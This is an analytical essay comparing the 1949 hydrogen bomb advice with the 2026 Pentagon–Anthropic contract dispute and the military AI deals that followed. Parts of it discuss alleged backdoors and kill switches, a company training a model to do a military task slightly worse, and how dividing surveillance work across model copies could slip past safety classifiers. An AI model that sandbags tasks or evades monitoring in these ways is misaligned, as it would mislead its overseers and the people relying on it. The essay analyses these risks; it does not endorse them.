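Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October (the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe). They heard from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the diplomat George Kennan, among others. In the technical part of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that only a full test, not theory, could show whether a design would work, but it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also said that once the fusion fuel could be lit, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power, because adding deuterium was cheap. The committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than ordinary atomic bombs.

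All eight members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, and they gave their reasons in two annexes, which they described as attached to the report but not part of it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the existing atomic stockpile would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say that developing it was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

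They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make an atomic explosion more efficient.

The commissioners split three to two. Their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), opposed the hydrogen bomb in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth also opposed it. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the weapon with the Pentagon's agreement. Dean thought that publicly renouncing the bomb might give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake Western European allies' confidence.

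All five had accepted the same eleven technical premises, including that the bomb would probably work, that it would take at least three years, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a similar time, and that it might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. They disagreed about how Moscow and the allies would react and about what kind of weapon a decent country should own. Their disagreement is a clear example of Dahl's point that technical knowledge doesn't settle the hardest nuclear questions.

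Other experts, including the physicists Edward Teller, Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, pressed for the bomb. Their allies included Strauss, Senator McMahon and McMahon's chief of staff, William Borden. They argued that the Soviet Union would get the weapon sooner or later, and that giving it up would at best make the United States a second-class power. They saw no moral difference between it and any other weapon. The Joint Chiefs did not want a crash programme on any scale, but thought the country could not accept a Soviet monopoly. McMahon chaired the joint committee that Congress had created to oversee the atomic programme, so this time some elected legislators took part, though in secret and mostly in favour of the bomb.

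Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. They recommended going ahead, Lilienthal with strong reservations. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced on 31 January that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he was more cautious, ordering the commission only to find out whether the weapon was feasible.

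That distinction didn't mean much, because the advisers had warned that nobody could find out whether the bomb would work without building and exploding one. The officials who advised Truman saw the difficulty too. In a passage of their recommendation quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, they asked whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". Truman ordered a review of national strategy the same day, but the weapons programme went ahead before the review was finished.

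### Whether the advisers overstepped

The advisory committee went beyond its job as written in the 1946 Act. Its members had no special knowledge of genocide or world opinion, and their claim that an American Super would not deter Moscow was a guess about Soviet politics. The commissioners did much the same, and told Truman that their role should be "more than that of experts". Smyth, franker than most, wrote that after eight years of thinking about such questions he was "keenly aware" of his "lack of special competence in this field".

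The advisers had good excuses for including moral judgments in their advice. The commission had asked them about use, and they kept most of their moral case in signed annexes, so Truman could see who held each opinion. He could accept the technical account and reject the rest, which is more or less what he did. The bomb's supporters were also making political and moral judgments. Two of them, Lawrence and Alvarez, had an interest in the outcome because they hoped to build the reactors that would supply the programme.

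A more serious worry is that moral opposition biased the technical estimate. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of making the Super look harder to build than it was. York replies that, given what anyone knew in 1949, a "better than even" chance of building it within five years could hardly have been a more positive estimate. Someone trying to stop the project would surely have given lower odds.

The forecasts can also be compared with what happened.

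| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945: other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start | First Soviet atomic test in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949: better than even chance of a hydrogen bomb within five years | First American test, "Mike", in November 1952, after three years |
| Lilienthal and the other commissioners, 1949: 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb | Mike released about 10 megatons, some 670 times as much |
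| Majority annex, 1949: "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade | First Soviet superbomb test in November 1955, after six years |
| The commissioners, 1949: Soviet development would probably take about as long as American | It took about twice as long |

The physicists judged the physics well, although they had some luck. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new way to use a small atomic explosion to ignite a very large fusion one, which nobody could have counted on in 1949. Scientists had also for years been close to right about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, yet most officials and members of Congress were surprised in 1949. Many had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and it didn't fit their view of the Soviet Union as backward.

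Nobody can test the larger claim that the United States would have been safe without the Super, but York estimated what would have happened if it had held back. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests a superbomb in November 1955, and the United States, starting its programme after the smaller Soviet fusion test of August 1953, succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956. He argues that a few months' difference would have mattered little, because going from a first test to a large arsenal takes years and the United States already had many atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton design. He thinks the Soviet Union would more probably have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the Mike test to show that a better design existed.

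York thinks the chance that restraint would have led to an agreement was much less than even, but that an agreement was worth a small risk. His reconstruction is careful, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly each side would have reacted, and he wrote it while Soviet archives were closed. Truman had to choose without knowing any of the dates in it.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant with a security clearance. In November 1953 Borden, by then out of government, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. Strauss, who had been outvoted on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now chairman of the commission.

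The commission's charges mostly concerned Oppenheimer's contacts with communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The commission also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it. At a closed hearing in April and May 1954, Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. This was a real security matter and the strongest part of the government's case. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

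The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason. In June, one day before his consulting contract ran out, the commission also voted against restoring his clearance, by four to one, with Smyth dissenting. It cited defects of character and imprudent associations, and said it had attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb.

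Presidents are entitled to choose their advisers, and officials who merely wanted a different one could have let Oppenheimer's contract lapse. But after 1954 the candid advice that Feaver expects became riskier to give, because any scientist with a clearance could see that candour might lead to losing it. The procedure was also unfair. The FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers and passed what it heard to Strauss, and the lawyers couldn't see some of the evidence.

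The decision against Oppenheimer, who died in 1967, stood for 68 years. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's powers, vacated it on 16 December 2022. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations, and that evidence of bias had since emerged.

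### A programme the government owned

During the 2026 dispute over military AI, commentators often compared AI with nuclear weapons. The difference that matters most for who decides is ownership. Truman could reject the advisory committee's advice without negotiating, because the government owned the designs, the material and the plants. The physicists who disagreed with him had no usage restriction to enforce.

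The Interim Committee consulted executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman on 1 June 1945, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Companies also ran much of the production as contractors, but they operated the plants for the government and had no bombs of their own to sell, nor any other customers for them.

The scientists could withhold their work. Many physicists left Los Alamos after the war and refused to work on a hydrogen bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The commissioners warned Truman that an all-out programme needed the support of leading scientists and might not get it. Enough of them eventually came back to do the work. A physicist who stayed away deprived the project of one worker but left the designs behind, whereas a frontier AI company that declines a contract keeps the model, the staff who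 understand it and the income from its other customers.

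## The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A physicist who disagreed with the government in 1949 could refuse to work for it, but he could not withhold the bomb itself. Anthropic, by contrast, owned the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026, when it refused to drop two usage restrictions from its terms. The Pentagon responded by trying to cut the company off from all defence business.

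### Two restrictions and a new rule

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's records contain no evidence that anyone there considered the company a supply chain risk before the dispute.

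In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language. The emails became public only in a court filing at the end of June.

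Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99% of the Pentagon's potential uses, PPC Land reported. That figure doesn't measure how important the excluded uses are, and a commander may care more about one of them than about many permitted uses.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier of AI services, giving officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all their contracts. He wrote in his AI strategy memorandum that the Pentagon must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would therefore have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one for machines.

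### Speed and imperfect alignment

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth also told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means training a model to reliably do what people intend, and no developer has fully achieved it.

Parts of the claim are technical. An engineer could estimate how often an imperfectly aligned model would misread an order, and an intelligence analyst could estimate how many months a rival would gain if the Pentagon waited for a better model. Hegseth gave neither estimate. Even with both, deciding how many mistaken strikes a few months' lead is worth would be a political judgment. Hegseth came close to saying so in the same memorandum, when he told his staff to approach "risk tradeoffs" and "other subjective questions" as if they were at war.

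He had the authority to make that judgment, and there is a good case for it. Waiting also leads to deaths if troops have to fight without a tool that would have helped them. But he gave the same answer for everything from office software to "kill chain execution", where a failure could do far more harm. He therefore made the decision without considering L in the threshold formula.

The factual part of his claim could also be wrong, and he did little to check it. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. He ordered measurements of how quickly the Pentagon deploys AI, how much its staff use it and what it does for their missions, but none specifically of how often the AI makes mistakes.

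### From a question about a raid to an ultimatum

That winter an Anthropic executive spoke to a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Court papers do not name the operation, but press reports linked the exchange to the 3 January raid in which US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Michael later cited the executive's remark as a sign of hostility, because Anthropic had questioned a use that its own terms clearly allowed.

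Nobody has shown whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that Anthropic had no objection to it. A commander might still reasonably be alarmed to hear that a supplier was asking about a secret raid. But Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so it has few ways to learn whether its product works there other than asking.

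By then both sides were arguing in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies in a long essay in January, and he gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said nothing about the model being insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency and designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers government systems. Or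 he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The Pentagon already had Claude, however, and wanted to change the terms of sale. The Act's regulations generally let a company turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, so Anthropic could have argued that these included its usage restrictions. The government might have answered that a private company's terms cannot override a national emergency. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide.

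Even a successful order might have achieved only part of what he wanted. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so lifting them would have required no change to the model. If Claude had then refused some tasks because of its training, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers to retrain it, and it is harder to compel people to do good research than to compel a factory to ship steel.

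Anthropic refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The remedies do conflict, since the designation would have removed Claude from military systems and the Act would have kept it there. But the two descriptions of Claude are not quite contradictory, because a military can depend on a product whose supplier it distrusts, and that was the Pentagon's complaint.

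The Pentagon had said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. If so, the restrictions would have limited it very little, and Anthropic would have given up little by trusting it. Both sides may have been thinking about later disputes over what the words meant. Fortune (2026) suggested that the disagreement could rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Anthropic could have taken the Pentagon to court over the meaning of a written restriction. Under "any lawful use", government lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a use was lawful, and their decision would often be final.

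### The government's response

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized him to impose that wider ban.

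The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department soon followed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break.

Michael finished the written analysis, a four-page memorandum, on Monday 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The Pentagon used two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252) and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and two courts later disagreed about whether it had used them lawfully. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its letter the same day.

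Even someone without technical knowledge could see two weaknesses in the memorandum as advice to a secretary. Hegseth had already announced the conclusion, and the adviser, Michael, was the official negotiating with the company. Pentagon regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiations. Michael told the court that his office had taken over assessments of AI because it had the expertise. That may well be true, but the people who know a subject best are often already involved in it, which is a common problem with expert advice.

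On 5 March Amodei tried to reassure customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered Claude only when they used it as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also apologised for an internal message, leaked the day before, that had called OpenAI's staff "gullible", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court dates the order to 5 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 3 June the Pentagon denied its request to reconsider.

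More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. The company told the court that if the designation and the wider ban took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. Other AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon that spring could see how much business they might lose by refusing.

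### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael's main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its "redlines". He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, and that it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He offered no evidence of how Anthropic could reach a model on a classified network.

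Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They said that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot open, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot update Claude the way a phone maker updates software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

These witnesses worked for a company with billions of dollars at stake, so a sceptical official should have wanted evidence beyond their statements. The Pentagon controls its networks and could have checked whether Claude had any outside connection. Its testers could also have looked for drift by giving the model the same prompts in January and June and comparing the answers. Michael said in March that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but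 in August the government did not tell the court that the audit had found any.

On 17 March, Michael said under oath that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the danger from new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

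The risk from new versions is a better argument. Developers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and a company that thought some military use was wrong could in principle train its next model to do that job slightly worse. Testers would probably notice open refusals, but they might miss a flaw that appeared only in rare circumstances, because they can try only a small fraction of the prompts that troops will eventually write. The Pentagon's own tests therefore help but are incomplete, and Anthropic's assurance about the off-switch does not address this risk.

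The same is true of every other company's models, though, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. Michael gave several reasons, including the company's contract terms, its statements to the press and the question about the raid. The most serious was that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic could fairly describe this as an offer to be flexible, but a commander could just as fairly see it as having to telephone a company during a battle.

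These reasons show that Anthropic was a difficult supplier, but they are much weaker evidence that it would commit sabotage. A company planning to corrupt its models secretly would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to argue about the terms in the New York Times.

### Whether Claude was reliable enough

Anthropic claimed, based on its training and testing of Claude, that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. Amodei's public statement included no error rate.

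Nobody outside the company could assess the claim from that statement alone. The Pentagon could have tested it by running Claude on its own images and mission records and comparing the results with those of trained operators. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His offer would have been more convincing if he had named the error rate at which Anthropic would lift the restriction. Without such a threshold, the company alone would decide when its product was good enough, and a restriction based on the product's current shortcomings could become permanent.

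An official had some reason to believe Anthropic's warning about reliability, since it went against the company's commercial interest and put far more than one contract at risk. Amodei also did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But the company also wanted to protect its values and reputation, and a warning about reliability is easier to defend to a defence secretary than a moral objection.

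The surveillance restriction had much less to do with reliability. Anthropic did tell the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Amodei mainly argued that a model can assemble purchased records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. How well a model can combine such records is a technical question, but legislators should decide whether the government may use it to do so. An AI company has no more standing to decide that than the advisory committee had on the question of genocide.

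### The chain of command and the right to refuse

Officials defended their position mostly by claiming authority over military decisions. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control belonged to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

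Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was free to choose other contractors. He promised to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier without disruption. The two sides disagreed about whether a limit on what a company sells amounts to a military decision.

The Pentagon's answer makes most sense from a commander's point of view. If an officer builds a plan around Claude and then finds that the contract forbids the next step, a company has taken away one of the officer's options. Joel Thayer made a careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty created when a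 supplier of something critical "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it signed the contract, and still built its plans on Claude. The company had said it would not sell certain services, as a shipyard might decline to build submarines. Unlike a military officer, it had never promised to support every lawful use of its model.

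A supplier's refusal works more like a veto when the customer has fewer other suppliers. When only one frontier model ran on classified networks, the Pentagon couldn't replace it for months, so Anthropic's limits constrained the military in practice. Once the Pentagon had cleared eight companies, the same refusal was much closer to a lost sale. Michael's later regret about relying on one model suggests that much of the power officials accused Anthropic of seizing had come from the Pentagon's own purchasing.

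None of this explains why the government had to do more than buy from someone else. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 12 March, and former senior national security officials did the same a few days later, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. They objected to the designation but may not have wanted the restrictions, since someone can believe that suppliers should not restrict military use and still think it wrong to label an American company a security threat for trying. Their support shows that people who had run the armed forces disagreed with the current leaders about what security required.

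### The phase-out and where things stood in November

US forces went to war with Iran at the end of February with Claude still in their classified systems. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic an unacceptable threat while planning to rely on its model for up to six months of fighting. Critics could call this proof that the Pentagon's fear was insincere. Officials could answer that removing a working tool overnight during a war would be more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

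The choice makes sense if the Pentagon feared future versions of Claude, because it had already tested the version it was using. It makes much less sense if officials believed, as Michael wrote on 2 March, that Anthropic could turn Claude off in the middle of an operation.

Other parts of the government soon wanted to work more with the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports around that time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

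The 180 days for removal ran out at the start of September with a tenth of the classified work still to be moved, which Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. He said the transition had "been great". One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect it to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

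Michael also wrote on X in early September that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave the FASCSA designation in place. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The case was still open in mid-November.

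## What OpenAI, Google and other suppliers agreed to

Google had to decide how far to support military AI eight years before Anthropic did. In the original Project Maven contract, the Pentagon hired Google to build machine-learning software that identifies and classifies objects in images, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The images included drone surveillance footage, and the results helped the military find targets. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google's managers first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it.

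Google then published a set of AI principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Because Google had made the pledge on its own, it could drop it without anyone else's agreement. No voter or elected official took part in either decision. Employees forced Google to make the pledge, but they had no more authority over military policy than the executives they were protesting against.

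### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI also banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, as did Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic for refusing an "any lawful use" clause, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites press reports that Emil Michael had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days earlier and that they had a rough framework within a day.

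The full agreement is secret. OpenAI published the clauses it considered relevant in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and described other terms in its own words. It listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

The main clause allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI did not name the protocols or say who decides whether a use complies with them.

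The agreement bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction goes only as far as those rules do. No US law bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A similar limit on other high-stakes decisions applies only where the same rules already require a human to approve them. The agreement also repeats the directive's requirement to test autonomous systems in realistic conditions before deployment.

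For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with existing laws and orders. These include the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies. The agreement also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". But all of these authorities were in force when the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a court order, a programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Requiring the Pentagon to obey them therefore rules out much less than most readers of OpenAI's announcement probably assumed.

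OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on a drone. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that monitors requests to a model and blocks some of them. The company says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines by running and updating classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

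These safeguards could work better than a promise, because a filter can stop a request before any harm happens, but they have gaps. Frontier models are still too large and slow to run on a drone, so the ban on installing them there barely restricts the Pentagon for now, and a model in the cloud can still suggest targets to a human. *The Pentagon's bombshell deal* points out that officials running a surveillance programme would naturally divide the work among many copies of a model, and that each copy might see too little to recognise the programme and refuse. An OpenAI engineer might recognise it, but would risk their career, and possibly prosecution, by exposing a classified programme.

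### The March amendments

The first version of OpenAI's deal drew so much criticism that the company announced changes within three days. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and asked Michael to rework it.

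On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences for its agreement with the Pentagon. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but OpenAI published no clause on that point. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language on 3 March.

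The mention of bought data matters because the original clause covered only "private information". US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, as Amodei had complained and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work and was a key figure in the negotiations, had told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse such data at scale. But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Despite her decade in national security, Mulligan was wrong about how the government interpreted the laws that OpenAI was relying on to protect Americans.

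As worded, the amendment appears to prohibit something the law allows. If it does, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of usage restriction it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### What the wording binds

Suppose the Pentagon buys location records for ten million phones to trace a foreign agent's contacts, and the model lists 300 Americans who were often near the agent. Most people would probably call this surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that the agent was the target and the Americans' details were incidental, so nobody "intentionally" monitored them. The lawyer could add that the words "consistent with applicable laws" limit the ban to what the law already forbids.

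Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, thinks the word "intentionally" may make the prohibition ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like that list. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funded, doubts that the Pentagon would count building files on citizens with a language model as "surveillance". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, was more favourable. He told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass surveillance. OpenAI has not published definitions that would settle the matter.

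Pentagon lawyers would be the first to judge what is lawful, as they would have been under the terms Anthropic refused. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract" if the Pentagon broke the terms. But under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can normally recover only money. If the deal is an "other transaction" agreement, as the prototype contracts suggest, OpenAI has whatever termination rights it negotiated, which are secret. Tillipman also notes that termination comes too late to stop the misuse that led to it. What happened to Anthropic could also deter suppliers from terminating.

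Laws and policies may also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models would remain under the current standards even if the government later loosened them. In the published clauses, however, only Directive 3000.09 has a date that fixes a particular version, and that date is attached to the testing requirement. The surveillance clause refers only to "applicable" Pentagon directives. The essay *All Lawful Use* reports that Mulligan said OpenAI had "intended" the phrase to mean the law at the time of signing, and replies that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself.

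The question became practical in June, when President Trump ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons policy. If the unpublished text freezes the old rules, the Pentagon must keep applying the 2023 standards to OpenAI's models. If it doesn't, a looser policy would also loosen the contract without renegotiation.

OpenAI's best reply to all this is that it controls its own safety stack. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that this control might constrain the Pentagon more in practice than the written restrictions Anthropic wanted. But she asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would expect the request to go through. Altman told his staff he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He was describing a safety stack that the government tolerates and could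 stop tolerating.

Michael had objected to Anthropic partly because he thought the company could interfere with a model during an operation, which Anthropic said it had no means of doing. Yet OpenAI says it can update the filters on a running system. Either the Pentagon accepted a greater risk of interruption from OpenAI than it had faced from Anthropic, or OpenAI has less control than it announced.

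### Google, xAI and the rest

Google signed its own classified agreement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the news site The Information. The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". It also states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable obligation. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, as Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock concluded that the government could use the models for anything lawful. He cautioned that the public has seen less of OpenAI's contract, so other clauses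 could undermine the company's assurances.

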